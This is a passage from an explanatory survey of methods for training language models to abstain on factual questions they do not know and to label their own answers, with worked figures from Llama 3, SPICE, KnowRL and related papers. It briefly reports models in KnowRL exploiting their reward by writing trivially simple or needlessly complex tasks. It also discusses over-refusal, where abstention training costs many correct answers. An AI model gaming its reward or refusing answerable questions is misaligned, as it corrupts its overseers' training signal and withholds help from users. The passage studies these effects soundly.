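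A model that writes its own questions could cover far more topics with little effort. But it can't write questions about something absent from its training data, so its questions will tend to stay close to what it has already learned. It can also write questions about things that don't exist. Suppose it generates a question about which king signed the Treaty of Velmora, a treaty that never existed. If 12 of 20 sampled answers name the same king, that answer gets a confidence score of 0.60, even though every answer that names a king is false.

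### Meta's procedure for Llama 3

One way around both problems is to take the subject from a text. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes a six-step procedure for producing factual training data, which it calls knowledge probing. Here are the steps, with an invented passage about a village bridge:

1. Meta takes a short passage from the pre-training data. This one gives 1887 as the year the stone bridge at Harrowmere opened.
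2. Llama 3 reads the passage and writes a factual question: "In what year did the stone bridge at Harrowmere open?"
3. Llama 3 answers the question several times, presumably without the passage in the prompt. It answers 1902, 1911, 1899 and 1902.
4. Llama 3 grades the answers for correctness, with the passage as a reference. All four are wrong.
5. Llama 3 grades how informative the answers are. All four name a year, so they count as informative. "That is hard to say" would not.
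6. Because the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, such as "I don't know when that bridge opened."

Meta uses the resulting data to encourage the model to answer questions it knows about and refuse those it is unsure of. The passage contains the right year, but the model learns to decline rather than to answer "1887". Meta says this stage of training should bring the model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

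One model does all the writing and grading, and no person marks the answers, but the labels are only partly self-generated because the passage supplies evidence from outside the model. In the fourth step, Llama 3 only has to compare 1902 with 1887, which is much easier than judging the answer from memory. The passage also helps catch confident mistakes. If Llama 3 had answered 1902 every time, its confidence score would have been perfect, but the answer would still have failed the comparison.

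The grades can be no more accurate than the passages they are based on. If a web page repeated the superstition about broken mirrors, the model would grade the superstition as correct. Meta acknowledges that pre-training data can be inconsistent or wrong, and also collected a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

Meta's account of the procedure leaves out how many questions it produced, how many answers it sampled for each, and how often the answers must be wrong to count as "consistently" wrong. The account also gives no measured effect on the model's errors and doesn't specify how to treat questions that Llama 3 gets right half the time.

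### Models that set their own problems

Several newer methods use reinforcement learning to train a model to write questions as well as answer them. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), people supply only a topic, such as algebra word problems. A proposer writes a problem and a solver answers it several times. The majority answer counts as correct, and the proposer earns a reward if the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a similar loop in which the model also scores the quality of its own work.

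The self-questioning experiments covered multiplication, algebra and programming. Factual questions would be harder to use. If half the solver's answers to a multiplication problem agree, the problem is probably at a useful level of difficulty. The same split on a factual question could mean that the model half remembers the answer, or that the question is about something made up, such as the fictional Treaty of Velmora.

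Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, dealt with this by giving the question writer documents, much as Meta did. One model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads one of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. As the Reasoner, it must answer without the document. Liu and colleagues argue that the questions would become simpler and more repetitive if both roles had the same information.

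The Reasoner gets a reward of 1 for matching the document's answer and 0 otherwise. The Challenger's reward depends on how much eight attempts by the Reasoner vary:

reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

Here v is the variance of the results, s(1 − s), where s is the share of attempts that are correct. With four correct attempts out of eight, v is 0.25 and the reward is 1. With one correct attempt, v is 0.109 and the reward drops to 0.37. If all eight are correct, or none, the reward is only 0.04. The Challenger therefore gains little from questions the model reliably answers or always gets wrong.

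The small model Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.8% over eleven tests before training, 40.7% after training without documents, and 43.9% after training with them. (The main results give 44.9% for the version with documents.) The model's own questions worked better than questions from a fixed model with 32 billion parameters, which gave an average of 43.0%.

These are tests of mathematics and general reasoning, and none measures how often a model states falsehoods. The questions also moved away from simple facts as training went on. The Challenger first used a passage about the solar system to write a question about the Moon's diameter. Later it turned the same passage into a geometry problem about eclipses on an alien planet. The reward discourages abstention, since the Reasoner gets 0 for declining and might get 1 for guessing.

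### Asking a model about its own limits

In *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), a model proposes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of verdicts that agree with the majority, so six verdicts of "feasible" and two of "infeasible" give 0.75. The published settings list a sampling temperature of 0 for these verdicts, which may be a misprint, because it would normally make all eight identical and the reward always 1.

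During training, Kale and Dhami noticed that the models had soon learned to exploit the reward by writing tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex, since verdicts on such tasks agree more often. One would expect this avoidance from a model that chooses its own questions. To limit it, the researchers had to write filters against near-duplicates, garbled text and words such as "image" and "video", which make a task obviously impossible for a text-only model.

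After 25 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's score for judging its own tasks consistently had risen from 33.6% to 43.1%, a relative increase of 28%, which is the paper's headline result. Kale and Dhami also tested the models on 1,000 answerable and unanswerable questions from an outside dataset, SelfAware, where Llama's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1 to 63.1. They did not test whether the models gave fewer false answers.

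Besides the filters, people contributed examples for the prompts. Graduate students checked the model's solutions to 50 feasible tasks, and the researchers checked its explanations for 50 infeasible ones. The idea of an infeasible task is also rather loose. Those written by Qwen 2.5 7B included a request to extract social security numbers from customers' emails, which a model might refuse for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

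### Turning uncertainty into "I don't know"

A model can be trained to abstain without writing its own questions. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) takes questions from four existing datasets and uses the model's uncertainty to determine which ones it should decline. Llama 3 8B gives one standard answer to each question, then ten more at a higher temperature so that they vary. Another model groups the ten by meaning, and the researchers compute their semantic entropy, which increases as the answers disagree more.

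The training target is "I don't know the answer" above a chosen threshold and the model's own standard answer below it. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 such examples then teaches the model when to abstain.

Accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer is a poor way to judge the result. Tjandra and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2,500 questions and gets 70% right. After training, it answers only ten and still gets 70% right. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but it has become nearly useless. They propose a measure called accuracy-engagement distance (AED) instead:

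AED = √[(I² + (N − C)²) / (2N²)]

N is the number of questions, C the number of correct answers and I the number of incorrect ones. A perfect model scores 0, and one that gets everything wrong scores 1. For a model that never abstains, AED equals its error rate. The two models in the example score 0.30 and 0.71.

| Test (AED, lower is better) | Before training | Semantic entropy | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
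| Full sentences, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.399 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.469 |
| Full sentences, other datasets | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.438 |
| Short answers, other datasets | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.508 |

The last column shows R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains the model to abstain on the questions it got wrong. Semantic entropy did better in every row, even though R-Tuning uses the correct answers, possibly because R-Tuning treats a lucky guess as knowledge, while semantic entropy treats it as a guess if the other samples disagree.

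The improvement over the untrained model is modest. AED fell by about 4% in the test for which the paper reports a reduction of up to 30.1% in "hallucination rates". The larger figure is also a fall in AED, but compared with a rival method that had made the model worse.

The method also relied on a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, to group the answers by meaning. When a small language model called DeBERTa did this instead, AED for full sentences rose to 0.411, worse than with no training. Tjandra and colleagues also used 500 questions with known answers to choose the best threshold for each dataset.

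### How many right answers abstention costs

Asaria and colleagues tested a signal that takes less compute on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The signal is the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer, so it requires only one answer per question. They set the training target to "I'm not sure" for the questions where the model was least confident, and kept the model's own answer for the rest. For comparison, they trained the same models to abstain according to an answer key, and adjusted the confidence threshold so that both versions answered about the same number of questions.

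There was no statistically detectable difference between training with confidence labels and training with the answer key. Of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B still gave, 16.4% were wrong with confidence labels and 14.9% with the answer key, compared with 44.5% before training. The methods may still differ, since each model was trained only once and tested on only 700 questions. Training on the model's own answers without any examples of declining made little difference, so the improvement came from declining.

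The percentages hide how often the models declined. These approximate counts follow from the published rates, assuming that the untrained models answered all 700 questions:

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 205 → 82 | 495 → 51 | 567 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 284 → 162 | 416 → 34 | 504 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 388 → 222 | 312 → 44 | 434 |
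| Qwen3 1.7B | 169 → 40 | 531 → 16 | 644 |
| Qwen3 4B | 238 → 51 | 462 → 12 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 295 → 109 | 405 → 24 | 567 |

Llama 3.1 8B avoided 268 wrong answers by declining to answer but lost 166 right ones, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. For the other models, the ratio was between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Asaria and colleagues report a ratio of roughly 7 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers and may come from a different threshold.

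Whether Llama 3.1 8B improved depends on the scoring rule. One common rule gives a point for each correct answer and nothing for anything else. Another also subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 388 | 312 | 0 | 388 | 388 − 312 = 76 |
| After training | 222 | 44 | 434 | 222 | 222 − 44 = 178 |

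Training lowered the model's score by 43% when wrong answers weren't penalized, but more than doubled it when the penalty was applied. The trained and untrained models score equally when the penalty for a wrong answer is 166/268, or about 0.62 points. Training made the model worse by Tjandra and colleagues' measure, AED, which rose from 0.446 to 0.485.

The rule without a penalty encourages guessing, because a guess might earn a point and can't lose one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same argument for penalising mistakes. If a mistake costs c points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure if c is 1, and more than 75% sure if c is 3. The threshold should be different for a pub quiz and a question about drug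 doses. TruthRL uses this kind of score as a training reward, but needs known answers to compute it.

Another way to count the correct answers lost by declining is to ask the declined questions again. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), the first prompt lets the model return "UNANSWERED", and a second prompt requires an answer to each question it declined. If many of these answers are right, the model was too cautious.

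A confidence threshold can't filter out wrong answers that the model is sure of. Asaria and colleagues' method trains the model to repeat every answer above the threshold, including these mistakes.

### When learned abstention fails to carry over

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and use a separate filter to hide its low-confidence answers. Training the model to decline is worthwhile only if it works better than the filter and carries over to new questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares the two approaches on Qwen3-14B and distinguishes progress in selecting answers from evidence that abstention is reliable across datasets.

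Whether a model declines to answer can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

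How well a model learns to decline also depends on the kind of mistake it makes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered falsely and to keep its answers to 1,000 others it had got right, separately for two kinds of false answer. When the false answers had little connection to anything the model knew about the subject, the trained model refused 82% of new questions of the same kind. When they came from real associations, such as giving the city where a scientist worked as her birthplace, it refused only 33%. The paper's explanation is that, for the second kind, the model's internal activity differs from subject to subject, so there is no common pattern to learn.

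*Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses UnknownBench to test how models handle questions about things that don't exist. The benchmark mixes answerable questions with an equal number that contain false premises or made-up concepts, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The researchers found unnecessary refusals in both their training data and the trained models' answers, so some of the excess caution may come directly from the training examples.

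### A laboratory's abstention data in 2026

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes a recent version of such data. As with Llama 3, the questions start from passages. A language model writes six question-and-answer pairs for each passage and supports each answer with a quotation. Filters reject questions that give away the answer or make sense only next to the passage, and the model can rewrite a rejected question up to twice. Further checks confirm that the passage supports the answer.

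A language model then reviews each question and replaces the answer with a marker for "I don't know" when that answer depends on a particular source or an unstated date, as with the calories in a product or a current statistic. General facts and clearly dated historical facts keep their answers. The marker identifies questions without a stable answer, whereas Meta's refusals cover facts that Llama 3 failed to recall.

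The team then tests the model's own knowledge by sampling four responses to each question, using a prompt that allows abstention. It keeps only the fully correct answers and the abstentions. If one response is right, two decline and one is wrong, the first three become training examples. If all four are confidently wrong, the team drops the question, whereas Meta's procedure would produce a refusal. Keeping abstentions on questions that another response got right could also make the model decline more than it needs to.

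The prompt comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. If the training examples also include this prompt, the model may learn to abstain mainly when it sees similar wording, and its score on that test may overstate how well it abstains elsewhere. GRATH's use of TruthfulQA's worked examples raised the same concern.

The K2 Team also used reinforcement learning to train a version of its largest model to follow instructions and abstain, then merged it with four other specialised versions. The team has released an unusual amount of its data and code, but its description of the abstention data doesn't include the number of examples or their effect on the model's errors. It also doesn't name the models that wrote and answered the questions. If the team used models other than the one it was training, the labels are not self-generated.

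## What can a model gain from its own answers if no new facts enter?

The passages used to create Meta's and the K2 Team's data supplied evidence from outside the model. Without such a source, a model that trains on its own answers learns nothing new about the world, because reworking its output can't add information that it lacked. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how such training could still help through a form of elicitation, which brings out knowledge that the model has but seldom expresses.

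That leaves three ways to reduce false answers. The model can start stating facts that it can identify as true but rarely writes. It can consistently give its most probable answer instead of giving it only some of the time. Or it can decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge, which removes false answers without adding correct ones.

### Knowledge that a model recognises but rarely states

How much a model could gain by the first route depends on how much unused knowledge it has. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this by pairing correct answers to a question with incorrect ones. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or P(True). The internal score comes from a probe of the model's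 hidden activations. If the probe ranks more pairs correctly than any external score, the paper calls the difference hidden knowledge.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and another language model graded the answers against the official one. If a model never gave the official answer, the researchers added it to the list of answers.

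One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are Gemma's scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
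| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would nearly always answer "BMW", but the probe ranked both correct answers highest. Averaged over the three models, the probe's knowledge score was 40% higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

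These numbers overstate what a model could gain from self-training, because the probe was trained on answers marked with an answer key. Gekhman and colleagues also measured accuracy when they used each scoring method to choose one of the 1,000 answers. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most common answer gave 22.0%, the most probable one 22.3%, and the one the probe scored highest 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to lists that lacked it, accuracy with the probe rose to 32.0%. Most of the possible gain was therefore in answers that the models practically never write, and a method that only chooses among a model's own attempts can't select those.

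Later work questions how hidden the knowledge is. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. Its probability of "yes" relative to "no" was still usually higher for the valid conclusions. This measure scored 0.887 at separating valid from invalid conclusions, where 0.5 is chance, and an internal probe scored 0.964. Moving the cutoff between yes and no alone raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.008.

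Like overconfidence, a misplaced cutoff doesn't harm answer pairs. It also doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, where the external scores were already rankings. But Villuri and colleagues also found that, on new data, ten visible features of the text predicted the correctness of freely written answers at least as well as probes did. A probe may therefore learn partly what right answers tend to look like. Two other studies found that hidden activations add little to what is visible from outside. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them raised error-detection scores by 0.002 to 0.06. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), adding activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most, which was within the noise.

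### Stored facts that larger models fail to recall

The case for unused knowledge in larger models rests on a different kind of test, one that doesn't need access to their activations. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the text that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without that text, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

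GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Thinking, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering, let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Models encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but rare facts were much harder to recall. Models also answered reverse questions less accurately than direct ones, but did no worse on them when they could pick the answer from a list.

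Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess, but some of the encoded facts may still be good guesses, because the preceding text narrows down the answer. Even so, their result suggests a use for self-training that the 2025 experiments on small models do not. A model could work out an answer by thinking, then train to give the same answer directly. They measured recall but trained no models, so they don't show how much of the lost knowledge this training would recover.

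### Judging answers better than writing them

To use such knowledge without an answer key, a model has to judge its answers better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the generation–verification gap and define it as

gap = accuracy of the answers after filtering − accuracy of all the answers

where the model does the filtering itself. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 40 are right. It accepts 50 of them, of which 25 are right. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 50%, so the gap is 10 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would have nothing to teach.

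Song and colleagues measured the gap on 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and on small sudoku puzzles. These are results for Qwen2 models of three sizes:

| Model | Factual accuracy | Factual gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 16.99 |

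The largest model could check a sudoku far better than it could solve one. On mathematics problems, medium and large models had positive gaps when they reasoned before judging, but the gaps disappeared within two or three further rounds of training. On factual questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size. Song and colleagues call such tasks unimprovable. Their explanation is that a model either learned the fact or didn't, and checking an answer draws on the same memory as writing it.

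This result is fairly close to the one in *Inside-Out*, although the two seem to conflict. Song and colleagues filtered the model's own answers, and when Gekhman and colleagues did the same without a probe, they gained only about one point. The large gap in *Inside-Out* appears when a trained probe scores the answers and someone else supplies the missing ones.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) helps explain when a gap exists between the facts a model can confirm and those it can state. The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and tested them during training. Every model could confirm a fact before it could state it. More training on the same facts usually closed the gap. Training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to state the old facts faster than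 the ability to confirm them.

The same pattern showed up in commercial models. For basketball games from 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people give different scores and one is right, the model will accept only the correct score in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88). For share prices, which are widely published, models could both state and confirm most of the facts. For old lottery numbers they could do neither. Self-training on facts can therefore help most with subjects that appear in the training text often enough for the model to recognise the answer but not to produce it reliably. The 70% figure assumes that both answers come from people, though, and a model is probably worse at rejecting its own wrong answers.

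Facts that have changed are especially difficult. After Davidson and colleagues trained a model on a new answer to an old question, it stated the new answer but confirmed both the old and new answers as true. Such a model could easily label an outdated answer correct.

### Sharpening the most probable answer

The second route needs no separate judge. Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any training that moves a model towards the answers it is most certain of. In the version they analyse mathematically, certainty is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

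The earlier example about the third president of the United States shows the effect. Suppose the model says Jefferson with probability 0.4 and each of three other names with probability 0.2. One form of sharpening rewards each answer by its log-probability, with the same kind of penalty β on straying from the starting model as in DPO. The best trade-off gives each answer a new probability proportional to

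p^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 0.5 the exponent is 3, and Jefferson's probability rises to 0.064/(0.064 + 3 × 0.008) = 0.73. With β = 0.2 it rises to about 0.96. The model now makes far fewer false statements about presidents, although it has learned no new facts about them.

Huang and colleagues prove when this kind of training succeeds. They count a model as sharpened if, on all but a small share ε of prompts, it gives its original most probable answer with probability at least 1 − δ. How hard this is depends on the coverage coefficient

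C = average over prompts of 1/p*

where p* is the original probability of the most probable answer. If p* is 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.02 on the other half, C is (2 + 50)/2 = 26. One method samples many answers to each prompt and applies SFT to the most probable one. Leaving out constant factors, the share of prompts on which it fails is at most

log(|Π|/ρ)/(δn) + C/N

Here n is the number of prompts and N is the number of samples per prompt, apart from a factor that depends on δ. |Π| is the number of models that training could produce, and ρ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With C = 26, N must be about 520 to reduce the second term to 0.05. The proof also assumes that the trained model is flexible enough to imitate the selected answers. Huang and colleagues show that a method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities, with the same number of samples for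 every prompt, cannot avoid the dependence on C in the worst case.

The theorem doesn't require the most probable answer to be true, so sharpening strengthens confident misconceptions just as confidence labels do. Huang and colleagues found that high probability often went with correctness on reasoning tasks, where picking the most probable of 50 answers usually beat the model's ordinary answer. On the obscure facts in *Inside-Out*, picking the most probable of 1,000 answers gained about one point.

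Training a model on its own answers doesn't by itself make it more certain. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out that training on exact samples from the model leaves it unchanged on average. In the paper's experiments, the model became more certain mainly because it was trained on the same answers twice, and partly because the sampling left out the least likely words. When the researchers removed both causes, the model's certainty didn't change.

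In most recent experiments, sharpening made existing abilities more reliable and added few new ones. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), self-training raised accuracy on a single attempt by about 13 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only 4 points. For most types of reaction, a vote among nine answers from the earlier model did as well as one answer from the later model. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) found that a self-trained model solved more problems than the original when both had 8 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 64.

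However, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a method that enabled a model to solve competition mathematics problems it had never solved in 32 attempts. The share of problems solved at least once rose by 4.8 to 16.7 percentage points on three tests. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether long training can do this in general. Mathematics is a favourable case because a model can reach a new answer by combining steps it already knows, but it usually can't work out a fact such as someone's birthplace that way.

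### The danger of training on unfamiliar facts

Training a model on correct, human-written answers to supply facts it lacks can make it less truthful. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by how often Google's PaLM 2-S answered them correctly under ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even in 160 extra samples. They then trained the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, all with correct answers.

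The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped early, before it had learned many of them, they did little harm. As the model did learn them, it got more of the test questions wrong, and a simple formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. When half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. That matches the measured fall from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after full training. In the worst case, after full training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions whose answers it had known best. After training on the best-known facts instead, it answered 98.4% of them correctly.

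*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that when a model can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, it can still lower its training loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. In one of the paper's multiple-choice tests, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C. The trained model then guessed B or C on new unfamiliar questions, but still favoured the right letter on familiar ones. By the same logic, training on confident answers to unfamiliar questions teaches a model to answer confidently when it doesn't know the answer.

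More recent work adds a second cause, interference between similar facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model that learned that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about a place called "Loc_fcfb42" did not cause these mistakes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

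Answers the model wrote itself should largely avoid both problems, because they seldom contain facts that are new to it. Gekhman and colleagues cite *FLAME* (2024) as support. *FLAME* trained a model on text from a pre-trained model, either working alone or able to look things up. Text written with lookup made the trained model less factual, probably because it introduced unfamiliar facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations* similarly found that the damage shrank when training kept the model's outputs close to its original ones.

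Kang and colleagues found a similar benefit when training a reward model, which scores texts for factual accuracy. One version learned from texts by GPT-3.5 and overrated claims about unfamiliar subjects. Another learned from texts by its own base model, which were mostly wrong on those subjects, so it learned to give such claims low scores. Reinforcement learning with the first version produced biographies in which 53% of facts were true, compared with 64% for the second. The second version's labels came from FActScore, though, not from the model itself.

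Training a model on its own answers is not always safe. If a model doesn't know when a bridge opened and writes "1902", training on that answer rewards a confident guess, the habit Kang and colleagues warn about. The remedy is the third route, declining to answer. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it got 36% of the questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong before the change, both with early stopping. They used an answer key to find the unknown questions, but models also carry a usable signal of what they know. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), probes separated known from unknown questions before the model had written a word, with scores of 0.89 to 0.95. The unknown questions were ones the model always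 got wrong, and questions it sometimes gets right would be harder to separate.

Training only on what the model knows best is also a mistake. In the experiments with PaLM 2-S, the best results came from training on facts for which the model's most likely answer was right under some prompts and wrong under others. Accuracy on similar test questions was 69.9% after training on these facts and 60.1% after training on the best-known ones. A self-labelling method that keeps only the model's most confident answers would throw away many of these examples, but one that keeps less confident answers will let in more wrong ones.

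### Which errors self-training can reach

These results imply different outcomes for different kinds of error:

| Starting point | Example | Predicted effect of self-training |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is already the most probable | Jefferson, in two of five attempts | Sharpening should be enough |
| A misconception is more probable, but the model rates the correction as more likely to be true | The smashed mirror | Training on the model's judgements helps, and sharpening does harm |
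| The model also rates the misconception as true | The smashed mirror, in a weaker model | Both do harm |
| The model stores the fact but almost never writes it | Volvo Buses | It helps only if thinking or a different prompt brings the answer out |
| The model never learned the fact | The colour of the Madrid kiosk | The model can only learn to decline |

Common misconceptions are a promising target because their corrections are also common. A model that has read about the mirror superstition has probably also read that it is false, and recognising a fact takes less exposure than stating it. It is less clear how many misconceptions belong in the second row rather than the third. The small models that Cho and colleagues tested judged TruthfulQA answers with close to chance accuracy, so the third row may be at least as common for them. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation*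 (2026) cites the same condition from work on reasoning, where training without outside labels succeeds only if the model already tends to prefer correct answers.

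## When are a model's own mistakes reinforced?

Some of the labels a model generates will always be wrong, but training on them doesn't always make the model repeat its mistakes. The harm depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors follow a shared misconception, because scattered errors largely cancel out. A model that keeps relabelling its own answers as it trains can also learn to give consistent answers instead of correct ones.

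### How random errors cancel

The first step of DPO shows this most simply. Let m be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, so that the loss is −log σ(βm). For one answer pair, training moves the model's parameters in proportion to

β · (1 − σ(βm)) · ∇m

where ∇m is the direction that widens the gap between the two answers fastest. The model starts out identical to the reference model, so m is 0, σ(0) is 1/2, and the pair contributes (β/2)∇m. If the two labels are the wrong way round, the pair contributes −(β/2)∇m, a push of the same size in the opposite direction. Suppose a share ε of the pairs have swapped labels, regardless of what the questions are about. The expected contribution is then

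(1 − ε)(β/2)∇m − ε(β/2)∇m = (1 − 2ε)(β/2)∇m

If 20 of every 100 pairs are wrong, 80 push the model towards the truth and 20 push it away. On average, the first step still points the right way, with 60% of the strength it would have if there were no errors. This may be part of why GRATH raised scores despite pairs like the one about the boat.

After the first step, the wrong labels gain influence. As the gap widens, the weight on a correctly labelled pair, 1 − σ(βm), shrinks, while the weight on a swapped pair, σ(βm), grows and pushes the model in the opposite direction. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the two effects cancel when σ(βm) reaches 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. Random errors therefore limit how far the model learns to separate true answers from false ones. If training goes on long enough, the model may also memorise individual wrong labels.

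The calculation fails when the errors depend on the subject. Suppose 20 of the 100 pairs are about superstitions, and the model has labelled all of them wrongly and the rest correctly. The overall error rate is still 20%, but among the superstition pairs ε is 1 and 1 − 2ε is −1, so training pushes the model towards the superstitions at full strength. The other 80 pairs can offset this only if they teach something that carries over to superstitions, such as a habit of taking questions literally.

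In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) proved the same (1 − 2ε) result for a common form of reinforcement learning. They also tested it on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model. They gave some answers false labels, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. Then they compared the direction of the resulting update with that of the update from true labels. In this table, 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. The estimates correct for sampling noise, so they can slightly exceed 1.

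| Share of answers marked wrongly | Random errors | Errors that follow the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When the labels came from the model's own majority vote, 7.5% of the marks were wrong and the score was 1.00. The model's mistakes on mathematics were evidently scattered. Wilson and colleagues predict that self-made labels will do worse where many questions share a misconception, citing TruthfulQA as an example, but they did not test this.

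### What a majority vote reinforces

In a majority vote, the model answers a question several times and the most common answer becomes the label. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with one possible right answer and one possible wrong answer. It gives the right answer with probability 0.7 on 60 of them and 0.3 on the other 40. Training then continues until the model always gives its majority answer.

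| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled answers that are right | 54% | 60% |
| Questions where the most probable answer is right | 60 | 60 |
| Confidence in the 40 wrong majority answers | 0.7 | 1 |
| Chance that ten sampled answers to a question all agree | 3% | 100% |

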